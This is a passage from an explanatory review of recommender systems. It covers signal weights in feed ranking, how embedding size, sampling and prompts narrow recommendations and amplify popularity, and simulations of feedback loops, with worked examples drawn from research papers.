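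Weights can also vary by topic. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments or shares. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, two of which said they also ranked political and health content differently. It also cites an experiment in which Twitter users looked at tweets that the engagement-based ranking had picked for them, and were less keen to see more of the political ones than of the rest. A rule like Facebook's must change how political posts rank against sport or family photos, so it is one of the more direct ways a weight could alter the mix of subjects in a feed.

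### A model for choosing weights

*Choosing the Right Weights* tries to work out mathematically what the weights should be. In its model, two producers each make one item, and the system has to decide which to show a single user first. One item has more value to the user, meaning the value the user would place on it after reflection. The system can't observe value, so it adds up weighted predictions of behaviour. Each behaviour has three properties:

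- Value-faithfulness is how much more the user tends to do it with the better item than with the worse one. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on many things they turn out not to value.
- Noisiness is the variance of the error in the system's prediction, which tends to be larger when there are few past examples to learn from.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs a producer to provoke the behaviour without making the item any better. Clickbait titles make clicks cheap to provoke.

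It might seem best for the user to weight each behaviour by its value-faithfulness. Milli and colleagues prove that this is wrong when some predictions are noisier than others. The weights most likely to put the better item first are proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction error

Suppose that saving an item has a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.06, and clicking has a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The formula gives saves a weight of 5 and clicks a weight of 10, so clicks should count twice as much as saves even though they are less faithful.

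| Weights (saves : clicks) | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Clicks only | 76% |
| Saves only | 81% |
| 3 : 1, in proportion to value-faithfulness | 83% |
| 1 : 2, from the formula | 87% |

Producers who learn the weights may try to exploit them. In the model, manipulation is equally hard for each of them and they have the same amount to gain, so they put in equal effort, which cancels out. The user is no worse off, and the best weights for the user stay the same. But the producers have wasted their effort, so they would prefer more weight on behaviours that are hard to provoke. The effect of noise on producers is less predictable, because they have little reason to manipulate a ranking that is nearly random or one so precise that a little manipulation won't change the winner.

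The finding that users lose nothing depends on the assumption that manipulation leaves an item's value unchanged. The political parties on Facebook don't fit it, because they said they had changed the content of their posts, and both sides of an argument can become angrier at once. Milli and colleagues note that the result would not hold if producers' effort improved their items. It would also not hold if the effort made them worse.

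They then tested the formula on data from links shared on Facebook in 2017, drawn from a collection of about 70 million. They calculated weights from one month's reactions and used them to rank the next month's links. To measure value, they assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and set the value of every other reaction to its correlation with "love". The formula's weights produced rankings with more value, by this measure, than either Facebook's actual weights or weights based on value-faithfulness alone. The top links also included less material that fact-checkers had rated false, and came from better-quality sites.

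The researchers' two sets of weights differed mainly over likes. Loves and likes had the most weight under value-faithfulness alone, while loves and wows had the most under the formula. This is probably because likes are far more common, so errors in predicting them are larger in absolute terms. If so, dividing by the variance would do roughly what X's engineers do by hand when they allow for rare actions. The gains in accuracy and site quality are the more persuasive results, because they don't depend on what "love" means. But no users saw the rankings, everybody would have received the same one, and somebody who thinks "wow" is the better sign of value would calculate different weights.

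Employees usually choose the weights using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement, rather than deriving them from a formula. Even a company that only wants users to come back has trouble finding the best weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this would take many large, long experiments, and that records of ordinary use mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users.

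The length of a test can reverse its result. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including a penalty on clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. Teams typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a team relying on such a test would have dropped the quality terms.

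### Measuring value instead of engagement

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to avoid hand-picked weights. They treated value as something that can't be observed directly but can be inferred from behaviour, as psychologists treat intelligence or personality. An item's score is then the probability that the user values it, given everything the user does with it.

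To estimate how often each behaviour means that a user values a tweet, the researchers needed an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that users almost never value the tweets they press it on. As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value and never on tweets they do value. If they press it on 0.8% of the tweets they reply to, then 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40%, of those tweets must be ones they don't value. If they press it on 0.2% of the tweets they retweet, only 10% of those are unvalued. In this example, a retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a reply, even though nobody has set a weight for either.

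The real model is more complicated because one action can depend on another. For example, users have to click on a tweet before replying to it. The researchers drew a diagram of such links to structure the model. Using data from millions of Twitter users, they found that retweets were the strongest evidence of value, followed by replies and then clicks. The model could also learn what combinations of actions indicate about value. A weighted sum can't do this, because a like adds the same amount whether or not the user is also likely to reply.

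This method replaces a long list of value judgements with a shorter one, but someone still has to choose the anchor and draw the diagram. A different anchor would change the meaning of "value". For example, if people mostly press "See less often" to get rid of subjects that upset them, the model will treat upsetting news as worthless. The method also relies on some rough estimates. One step compares tweets that Twitter showed at random with tweets its algorithm chose, on the assumption that the chosen ones are more valuable. The researchers point out that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

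Researchers disagree about what replies indicate. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn that a user may reply to a tweet out of anger. Li and Gao class likes and retweets as instant reactions, but replies and quotes as thoughtful responses because they require reading and writing. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that actions requiring more effort tend to be better signs that a user will keep returning. These views are compatible if people often return to a service to argue, but in that case a high reply weight serves the company's aim better than the user's. X's own estimate of a reply's value changed by more than half between 2023 and 2026.

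### 2,083 ways to weight the same posts

Posts A and B changed places because each had the higher value on a different prediction. To find out how much weights matter for more typical posts, Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 scoring system and ran it on tweets about the 2024 US election. Their model predicts replies, retweets, likes and quotes. They simulated how widely the system would distribute 2,500 tweets that linked to sites on a list of unreliable sources and 2,500 that linked to mainstream news. They call this exposure, and in the simulation it is proportional to the tweet's score.

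Li and Gao define the exposure gap as the average exposure of low-credibility tweets minus that of high-credibility tweets. The name is slightly misleading, because low-credibility tweets already had less exposure, averaging about a third as many views as high-credibility tweets among those used to check the simulation. When Li and Gao write that a change widens the gap, they mean that it shifts the difference in favour of low-credibility tweets.

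They tried 2,083 sets of weights, covering the range of ways to divide the total among the four actions. Of these, 74.3% widened the gap compared with the 2023 weights. Halving the reply weight widened it slightly. X's 2026 weights made no statistically detectable difference to the gap and hardly changed the order of the tweets. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of the other weightings did not change the order much either, and 1,489 of them had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the published order.

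Weights have little effect when the predictions rise and fall together. If a tweet by a famous author is likely to get more replies, likes and retweets than a tweet by an unknown one, it will rank higher under any positive weights. However, two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ in ways that users would notice. In a list of 1,500 candidates, roughly the number X's 2023 system considered for each request, a rank correlation of 0.995 is consistent with a typical move of about 43 places. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X now shows 35 posts at a time, so moves near the top of the list could change many of the posts users see, while moves in the middle would go unseen.

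Changing the form of the score had a larger effect than changing the weights. In a weighted sum, likes can always make up for missing replies at a fixed rate, whatever the weights are. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates of this kind puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so no choice of weights can escape it. They therefore added a gate, which multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1:

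gated score = S × σ((T − θ) ÷ s)

T is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, s sets how sharply the gate opens, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when T equals θ. With the 2026 weights, replies contribute 0.10 to post A's score and 0.20 to post B's. If θ is 0.15 and s is 0.05, the gate multiplies A's score by 0.27 and B's by 0.73. A's score falls from 0.30 to 0.08 and B's from 0.27 to 0.20, so B ranks above A again, even though the weights are the same.

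In the simulation, the gate reduced the gap more than any of the 2,083 weightings did. The best weighting, which put all the weight on quotes, achieved 74.6% of the gate's reduction. Among weightings that kept the order close to X's (a rank correlation of 0.95 or more), the best achieved 24.3%.

These comparisons may exaggerate the gate's advantage. The simulation sets exposure by comparing each score with the median, so a rule that only spread the scores further apart could push low-credibility tweets further behind and appear to help. When Li and Gao held total exposure fixed, the low-credibility share fell by about 5% at one threshold and about 8% at a stricter one. The top 10% of tweets were also the same with or without the gate, so a feed that showed only the highest-scoring posts might change little.

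The gate does not particularly demote false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. Volunteer fact-checkers on X had added notes to some tweets, mostly to mark them as misleading, and these tweets also relied less on instant reactions than similar tweets without notes.

### Weights and variety

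There is little direct evidence about how signal weights affect variety. Li and Gao measured the credibility of sources, but a feed could contain only reliable newspapers and still cover one subject all day. Their simulation also gives each tweet a single score instead of one for each viewer, so it can't show whether people's feeds become more alike. It does provide evidence about concentration. Under the 2023 weights, the Gini coefficient of simulated exposure was 0.91, and the top tenth of tweets received 82.5% of it. Calculating the same figures for all 2,083 weightings would show how far the weights alone can spread attention. *Choosing the Right Weights* measured value to users, misinformation and the quality of sites, and its model of one user and two items doesn't include variety.

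Changing a weight could increase or reduce variety, depending on which posts attract which actions. Suppose three users have the same predictions as in the first example. Post A is the same viral joke for all three, but post B is a different post for each user, a question about their own hobby. With a reply weight of 13.5, each user sees their hobby question first. Cutting the weight to 5.0 puts the joke first for all three, which makes their feeds more alike and concentrates attention on one post.

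The same cut has the opposite effect if everybody wants to reply to the same post about a national political dispute, but the post each person wants to like is a photo from their own cycling club or choir. All three users saw the political post first under the old weight, and each sees a different photo first under the new one. An engineer who knew only the weights could not tell whether the cut had made the users' top posts more alike or more varied.

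X's bonus for mutual follows could make users' feeds overlap less while reducing the variety within each feed, because each user would see more posts from people they already know. If each hobby question came from a friend who follows the user back, its score would rise to 0.87, and all three users would again have different posts at the top.

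## How do settings chosen for accuracy or cost narrow recommendations?

Signal weights only combine predictions a model has already made, while other settings limit what the model can predict. Engineers usually choose these other settings to make predictions more accurate or the system cheaper to run. The best-studied example is the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers the model stores for each user and each item.

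### How many rankings fit into a few numbers?

When a model represents each user and each item with one number, the dot product is those two numbers multiplied together. This allows only two rankings. Users with a positive number get the items ordered from the largest number to the smallest, and users with a negative number get the reverse. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, identify these two rankings as the popularity order and its reverse.

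A user embedding made of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, and only the arrow's direction affects the ranking. As the arrow turns through a full circle, any two items swap places in the ranking twice, at the two directions where their scores are equal. A catalogue of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so there are at most 999,000 swaps and at most 999,000 different rankings.

For n items and d dimensions, Ohsaka and Togashi prove that the number of different top-K lists is at most

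n^min(K, 2d)

With 1,000 items, lists of ten and two dimensions, the formula allows at most 1,000⁴, or 10¹², different lists. (The turning arrow gives a smaller maximum because the formula is simplified to cover any number of dimensions.) If a model could produce any list, there would be 1,000 × 999 × … × 991, or about 10³⁰, possible lists.

Even with only 999,000 possible lists, a small service could give every user a different one, yet some items could never come first. In the earlier example with numbers for "funny" and "informative", the comedy sketch had (2, 0) and the lecture (1, 2). Suppose the catalogue also has a concert film with (1, 0.5). Both its numbers are below the other two items' average of (1.5, 1). If users' own numbers are positive, the concert film always scores less than that average, so for every user, the sketch or the lecture scores higher. Adding a third number,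 for "musical", can let the concert film come first. If it has a 2 there and the other items have 0, it scores 7.5 for a user with (3, 1, 2), while the sketch scores 6 and the lecture 5.

Each extra dimension multiplies the formula's limit by n², until 2d reaches K. At five dimensions, the limit for lists of ten is 10³⁰, so the formula no longer rules anything out. Most real models have far more than five dimensions, so if small ones still give narrow recommendations, this limit cannot be the only reason.

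### Tests on films, songs and products

Ohsaka and Togashi tested the effect with matrix factorisation, the simplest kind of dot-product model. They used film ratings from MovieLens, listening records from the Million Song Dataset and product ratings from Epinions. They tried 64 to 4,096 dimensions for films and songs, and 8 to 512 for the smaller Epinions catalogue.

On all three datasets, the smallest models were less accurate than larger ones and recommended items that were much more popular. Adding dimensions did not always reduce popularity bias, however. On MovieLens, popularity bias was lowest at 512 dimensions, while accuracy kept improving until 1,024. On Million Song, the most accurate model also had the least popularity bias.

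The researchers measured catalogue coverage on MovieLens and Epinions, but skipped Million Song because the experiment would have taken too much computing. For each dimension, they varied the model's other settings to see which combinations of accuracy and coverage were possible. Larger models could cover more of the catalogue and spread recommendations more evenly. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed substantially in coverage.

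Ohsaka and Togashi attribute the low coverage to the limited number of rankings that a small model can express. Their formula can't establish this for MovieLens, because even at 64 dimensions it doesn't rule out any list of up to 128 films. They also prove a second result, which may explain more. Suppose every user's embedding ranks a group of hits above a group of obscure songs. If another song's embedding lies halfway between those of two hits, its score is the average of theirs, so it also ranks above the obscure songs for every user, even if few people have played it. The region in which songs have this advantage grows as either group gets larger.

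### Choosing a model on accuracy and cost

Embeddings with more dimensions cost more to store and train. If a service has 100 million users and stores each number in four bytes, the user embeddings take up about 26 gigabytes at 64 dimensions and 410 gigabytes at 1,024. Training costs can grow even faster, because some of the work in a standard method grows with the cube of the dimension. A team with two equally accurate models has a good reason to choose the smaller one. If nobody measures coverage, the team may not notice that it has also chosen narrower recommendations.

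Researchers have overlooked the dimension too. Ohsaka and Togashi observe that studies of new methods often tuned other settings but didn't investigate this one. In one influential comparison, the new model had 600 dimensions and the older method only 200, so some of the new model's advantage could have come from the extra dimensions.

A newer comparison shows how much an accuracy score can miss. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) tuned several conventional recommender systems and used each to recommend ten books to each of 1,398 people. Their results include nDCG, an accuracy score that gives more credit for ranking relevant items near the top, and recall, the share of relevant items that the system found.

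| Method | nDCG | Recall | Different books recommended, out of 2,234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular books | 0.009 | 1.4% | 17 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.032 | 5.9% | 15 |
| Books that similar users liked | 0.032 | 4.7% | 1,372 |

A team that looked only at nDCG would see no real difference between the last two methods, while one that preferred recall would choose matrix factorisation, and almost 14,000 recommendations would go to 15 books. The methods differ in more than embedding size, so this is evidence about the effect of choosing models by accuracy, not the effect of embedding size.

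Accuracy and coverage do not always conflict. In the same study's MovieLens test, the most accurate method recommended 744 of 1,862 films, while a clearly less accurate one recommended only 67. A team can sometimes increase variety without losing accuracy, but only if it measures variety.

The rule for choosing which scored items to show can also narrow recommendations. A system that always shows the three highest-scoring items will never show an item that ranks fourth for everybody. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), showing users the three highest-scoring films led to 56 of 100 films being recommended. Drawing at random from films with high predicted ratings raised that number to 95.

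### Why models amplify popularity

The small models in these tests exaggerated the differences in popularity in their data, and larger models do too. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of the recorded interactions but filled over 99.7% of the places in a matrix factorisation model's recommendations. The top 0.6% alone filled more than 63% of them.

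Lin and colleagues explain this by analyzing the table of all the scores a model predicts, with a row for each user and a column for each item. They use singular value decomposition, which can split any such table into simple layers that add up to the whole table. Each layer has one pattern across the items, and each user follows that pattern to some degree, possibly in reverse. Each layer also has a strength, called its singular value.

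1. The pattern in the strongest layer is almost exactly item popularity. Across three models and three datasets, the cosine between the two was about 0.99, where 1 would mean identical proportions.
2. Weaker layers contain the differences between users' tastes, such as a preference for jazz over pop.
3. The embedding dimension limits how many layers a model can keep. When the dimension is small, the model loses weaker layers and the popularity layer makes up more of what remains.

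Suppose four layers have strengths of 10, 4, 3 and 2. The first layer accounts for 78% of the total squared strength (100 out of 129). If the model can keep only the two strongest layers, the first layer's share rises to 86% (100 out of 116).

Suppose the popularity layer gives a jazz fan a score of 0.8 for a hit and 0.3 for a jazz album. The layer that separates jazz from pop subtracts 0.2 from the hit and adds 0.5 to the album, so the album ranks first, with 0.8 to the hit's 0.6. If the model has too few dimensions to include the second layer, the hit ranks first. On MovieLens, Lin and colleagues found that the share of popular items in recommendations rose as they reduced the dimension, which supports Ohsaka and Togashi's finding.

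The length of training has a similar effect. Training adjusts the numbers in small steps, and the strongest layer grows fastest, so the model recommends mostly popular items early on. It becomes less biased as the other layers slowly catch up. If a team stops training early to save computing time or to avoid fitting random patterns in the data, the model keeps more of this bias.

*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) offers an explanation of how popularity gets into the embeddings under a common training method, which compares an item a user chose with one the user didn't. Each time somebody plays a song, training moves the song's embedding a little towards that listener's. A hit has so many listeners that these movements average out, and its embedding points towards the typical user. An obscure song's embedding moves towards those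 of its few listeners, who may be unusual. Hits therefore share a direction that suits most users fairly well.

Lin and colleagues' proof assumes that popularity follows a power law, a particular kind of steep decline from the most popular item to the least. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) extends part of the proof to any distribution, under certain conditions. But popularity isn't always so dominant. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, measured a similar alignment in a model of Alibaba shopping data and got 0.53. The two results are not directly comparable, because Cheng used the logarithm of popularity and first subtracted each user's average score. The most popular items in this dataset also had a fairly small share of the views.

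### Models that pass information between neighbours

Some recommender systems exaggerate popularity further by using a graph, a network that links each user to the items that user has chosen. In LightGCN, a widely used model, each layer (here a step in the calculation, not a layer of a score table) rebuilds a user's embedding from the embeddings of the items the user chose, and each item's embedding from those of its users. With one layer, a user's embedding reflects the user's own items, and with more layers it also reflects what people with similar histories chose.

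Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, worked out why graph convolutions favour popular items. During training, an item's influence on the users it can reach grows roughly with its number of users to the power of 1.5, so an item with 100 times as many users as another has about 1,000 times the influence. Users' embeddings move towards those of popular items, which raises the items' dot products with those users. Each additional layer lets popular items reach more users. The derivation assumes that other influences are about equal for all items, which looked roughly true in the data Chen and colleagues checked.

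They also tested LightGCN on data from Gowalla, a service where people shared the places they visited. As they added layers to the model, recall rose and the share of recommendations going to places outside the most popular 20% fell sharply. A team that chose the number of layers by recall would also have increased popularity bias.

In Di Palma and colleagues' newer comparison, the bias of LightGCN depended heavily on the data. On books, its recommendations were almost as popular as a list of bestsellers, and it recommended only 112 titles. On MovieLens, it recommended 1,136 of the 1,862 films, but it was much less accurate there than a system that only recommended the most popular films, so at least some of that variety probably came from poor predictions.

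### Sampling, penalties and labels

Catalogues are often too large to compare each chosen item with every other item during training. Engineers therefore use negative sampling, which compares the chosen item with a few others drawn from the catalogue. They have to decide how often to draw popular items.

Cheng's analysis shows that the way engineers sample items for training can change which ones a model ranks first. For example, a hit might account for 10% of all plays and a jazz record for 0.1%, while among jazz fans the figures are 20% and 2%. If every item is equally likely to be sampled, a well-trained model ranks the two by their share of jazz fans' plays, so the hit ranks first. If engineers sample items in proportion to their popularity, the model ranks them by their share of jazz fans' plays divided by their share of all plays. That ratio is 2 for the hit and 20 for the jazz record,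 so the jazz record ranks first. Engineers can restore the first ranking by correcting for the sampling afterwards.

Both rankings are reasonable, since the first better predicts the next play and the second better shows what is distinctive about jazz fans' taste. Cheng tested a related choice on data from 1,413 Alibaba shoppers and 20,000 products. One model had to learn popularity in its embeddings. The other received popularity as a separate number during training, and Cheng added recent popularity back when ranking the products.

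| | Popularity inside the embeddings | Popularity added separately |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the top 50 | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| nDCG in the top 50 | 0.187 | 0.214 |
| Share of the catalogue recommended | 98% | 73% |

The difference in recall could be due to chance, but the improvement in nDCG was clear. Neither accuracy measure would give a team a reason to reject the second model, which stops recommending a quarter of the catalogue. One advantage of the second model is that engineers can see its popularity term and reduce the weight, which Cheng had set to 1. The test allowed products that shoppers had already viewed, so it may not predict how well either model helps people find new ones.

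Regularisation is a penalty that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, and engineers choose how strong it is. Lin and colleagues designed a penalty on the strongest component of the model's score table. As they increased it, the share of popular items in the recommendations fell, while accuracy improved up to a point and then declined.

The choice of training labels has had less attention. Ohsaka and Togashi counted a user as liking a film or product only if the user rated it above four, and they did not test other cut-offs. A lower cut-off would give the model more examples, including some items that users liked only moderately, but its effect on coverage is hard to predict.

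### Recommenders built on language models

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and can recommend items without training on a service's own records. Di Palma and colleagues gave two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, a list of things each user liked, asked for 50 recommendations, and evaluated the top ten.

| | Items ChatGPT-4 recommended | Items the best collaborative filtering method recommended | Which was more accurate (nDCG)? |
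|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,004 of 2,234 | 1,888 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Music | 944 of 1,507 | 831 | Collaborative filtering |
| Films | 553 of 1,862 | 744 | Collaborative filtering |

ChatGPT-4 favoured popular items, but far less than a list of bestsellers would. Its measured accuracy may be inflated, because language models can memorise public datasets during training. Di Palma and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of one version of MovieLens.

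Other evidence about popularity bias is mixed. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which language models showed less popularity bias than conventional recommenders, and careful prompts reduced it further. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared models' errors on popular and less popular items and concluded that the bias persists.

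A language model's size may matter much as the embedding dimension does. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated shoppers' choices and repeatedly retrained recommenders on them. Some were generative recommenders, which produce codes for items. Among versions of one model with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones kept using a wider range of codes and were less likely to lose niche products.

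How engineers build the codes can also affect the range of recommendations. When one model recommended office products, codes based on shoppers' past behaviour led to a narrower range than codes based on product descriptions, perhaps because the behaviour already reflected popularity. With another model, the two kinds of code gave similar results for office products, and the behavioural codes did better in some respects for toys.

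### Prompts and candidate lists

The wording of a prompt is a setting, and engineers may choose it for reasons unrelated to variety. Di Palma and colleagues tried 30 prompts. When they only told ChatGPT what a user liked and asked for recommendations, about 71% of the lists were too short or contained repeats. When they added worked examples, about 44% still had duplicates. They chose a prompt telling ChatGPT to act as a recommender system, which eliminated the duplicates. This improved variety in one way, but they did not report how the prompts affected coverage. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) compares prompts by accuracy and recommends ones that clarify the task and its goal.

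Adding information about the user to a prompt can change which kind of variety is lost. In an experiment in *The Basic B*** Effect*, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a person already followed. A generic prompt contained nothing about the person, while a personalised one gave their age, gender, some other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. With both prompts, GPT-4o chose more popular pages than random picking would have, but the effect was over 2.5 times as large with the generic prompt. The personalised prompt reduced the range of topics more. All these differences were small.

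The differences were larger when the study compared people's own choices of films, books and podcasts with those of another model, GPT-5-mini. With the generic prompt, the model chose items that were far more popular than people's own choices, but each set was slightly more varied. With the personalised prompt, it chose less popular items than people did, but each person's set was less varied by one of two measures. So the generic prompt mainly made different people's sets more alike, while the personalised one could narrow each person's range.

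Both problems also got worse when the model picked items one at a time instead of choosing the whole set together, and when the description of each user listed past choices of the same kind of item, such as films, instead of giving a general summary. Engineers might reasonably expect the more specific information to improve a recommendation.

*Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports that language models gave more varied answers when the prompt began with random words or a random sentence. The models were asked repeatedly for lists of ten things, such as popular Hollywood actors. These were not personal recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra items would have suited anyone.

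A language model often chooses from candidates that another system has selected rather than searching a whole catalogue. It cannot recommend anything missing from that list, and the other items on the list can influence its choice. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tended to choose popular answers over less popular correct ones. The strength of this tendency depended on which wrong answers the researchers listed. A recommendation has no single correct answer, but the result suggests that a model may be less likely to recommend an obscure film from a list full of hits than from a list of other obscure films.

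Reordering the same candidates can change which one a language model chooses. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often this happens and proposes a method that avoids it by scoring each candidate separately. In its tests on books and music, every method became less accurate as the list grew longer. Longer lists also take more computing, so engineers have two reasons to keep them short. If they shorten a list by dropping the candidates with the fewest past plays, the obscure ones will never reach the language model.

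## Does narrowing build up as a system learns from its own recommendations?

When a recommender system trains on choices it has influenced, the feedback loop can make an item's small lead grow even if that item is no better than its rivals.

Suppose a music service has two songs that people like equally. By chance, song A has 6 plays and song B has 4, and the system always recommends the song with more plays. In the next 100 choices, listeners follow the recommendation 50 times and split the other 50 evenly between the songs. Song A gets 75 new plays and song B gets 25. The totals are now 81 and 29, and song A's share has risen from 60% to about 74%. An engineer who looked only at the totals would conclude that listeners strongly prefer song A.

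The share soon levels off. Another 100 choices bring it to 74.3%, and it can never pass 75%, because a quarter of all new plays still go to song B. If people followed the recommendation 80% of the time instead of 50%, the limit would be 90%.

The outcome also depends on the rule for choosing what to recommend. If the system recommended each song in proportion to its plays, 30 of the 50 people who follow recommendations would hear song A. So would 25 of the people who don't, making 55 new plays, and song A's share would fall to 61 out of 110, or 55%. Its lead would shrink further with each repetition. So a system can learn from its own recommendations without narrowing. The first version narrows because somebody decided that it should always recommend the song with the most plays.

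### How recommendations can create a hit

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out a general version of this example. In their model, a person left alone would choose product A with probability p, and follows the recommendation with probability r. The system recommends whichever product has sold more. If A stays ahead in the long run, its share settles at

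p(1 − r) + r

and if B stays ahead, A's share settles at p(1 − r). With two equally liked songs and r = 0.5, these values are 75% and 25%, and early luck decides which song gets the larger share.

Chance can also make the less preferred product the bestseller. If 70% of people would choose A on their own (p) and half of all choices follow the recommendation (r), A ends up with either 85% or 35% of sales. Starting from one sale each, the chances of these outcomes are 73% and 27%. In the second case, the 65–35 split is slightly more even than the 70–30 split without recommendations. But the first case is more likely and much more lopsided, so on average the recommendations concentrate sales. Fleder and Hosanagar found the same for most values of p and r.

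They then simulated a market of 50 shoppers and 50 products. Each shopper preferred some products to others and knew about only a few at the start. One recommender suggested the product that sold best among shoppers with similar purchases. The other did the same but gave less weight to products that were popular overall.

| | No recommendations | Best seller among similar shoppers | Same, with popular products discounted |
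|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the second recommender, the average person bought a wider range of products, but total sales became more concentrated. Researchers now call this combination the diversity paradox, and it also arose in the six-film example. The increase in concentration was slight, however, and in 17% of the simulated markets the second recommender spread sales more widely.

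The comparison in the table assumes that shoppers had no other guide. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave them a list of the five best-selling products instead, the Gini was 0.85. Sales were more varied with either recommender than with that list.

### Training once or repeatedly

Researchers can find out how much of the narrowing comes from repeated learning by comparing a system that keeps learning with one that stops. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) did this with 100 simulated users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds of random suggestions. Others started after ten rounds and then retrained every round.

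Chaney and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have both chosen, divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If Ana and Chloe have each chosen two films and share one, the index is 1/3. People with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat, so they subtracted the overlap that the same pairs would have had with an ideal recommender, one with exact information about how much each person would value each item.

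When the systems trained only once, similar users overlapped more than they should have, but only briefly. The excess kept growing if the systems retrained every round, for every method except random recommendation. Users did not value what they chose correspondingly more as they became more similar, and those who got less value than others tended to be the ones who had become most like their nearest neighbours.

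This is some of the most direct evidence that learning from one's own recommendations can cause homogenisation, but the two schedules differed in other ways. The systems that retrained started with fewer rounds of random data and had 90 rounds in which to influence people instead of 50, and both differences could have increased the overlap. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times per method instead of ten. They found the same broad pattern, but they kept the same schedules, so their result doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effects of these differences.

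### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

The users in that simulation were invented and could never choose the same item twice. In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues instead started from real records of repeated choices, taken from Last.fm and from Americans who had volunteered their Amazon purchase histories. After filtering, the Amazon data had 1,021 users and 1,448 items, which seem to be kinds of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The Last.fm data had 366 users and 9,254 artists.

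The first six months of records served to train and test the recommenders. The simulation then ran for 24 months:

1. Each simulated person was active on the same days as the real one and made the same number of choices.
2. For each choice, the person followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and picked from its list of 20 items. Items with higher scores were more likely to be picked.
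3. Otherwise, the person chose independently from a separate set of items.
4. At the end of each month, the recommender retrained on the simulated choices. After the first year, it used only the latest 12 months and the original data.

The researchers tested eight algorithms at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and ran each combination five times. The algorithms were a method that recommends items often chosen by the same people (ItemKNN), matrix factorisation (BPR), a neural network (NeuMF), three that use a graph of users and items (NGCF, SGL and SpectralCF), and two that also use information such as age or product category (DeepFM and DCN-V2).

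To measure individual diversity, they calculated a Gini coefficient for each person, which is higher when a few favourites account for most of that person's choices. At the end of the two years, people on Last.fm who followed recommendations more often had a much lower Gini, meaning they spread their listening more evenly, whichever algorithm they used. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some algorithms diversity was lowest among people who followed recommendations moderately often.

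Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated as adoption of recommendations rose. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. On Last.fm, total demand changed much less, and ItemKNN directed some listening to obscure artists.

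Users also became more alike on Amazon. As adoption rose from none to full, the average overlap between two users' histories more than doubled with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. On Last.fm the largest increase was about 15%, and overlap fell slightly with ItemKNN. Barlacchi and colleagues think this is because Last.fm users have so many more artists to choose from that their histories rarely overlap.

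An engineer could have anticipated the differences between algorithms on Amazon from the tests run before the simulation began. In those tests, the three algorithms that later made users most alike recommended less than 8% of the items, and SpectralCF less than 2%, while the other five recommended at least 39%. Some of the concentration that appeared over two years was already visible in the first lists, before any system had learned from its own recommendations.

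### The diversity paradox

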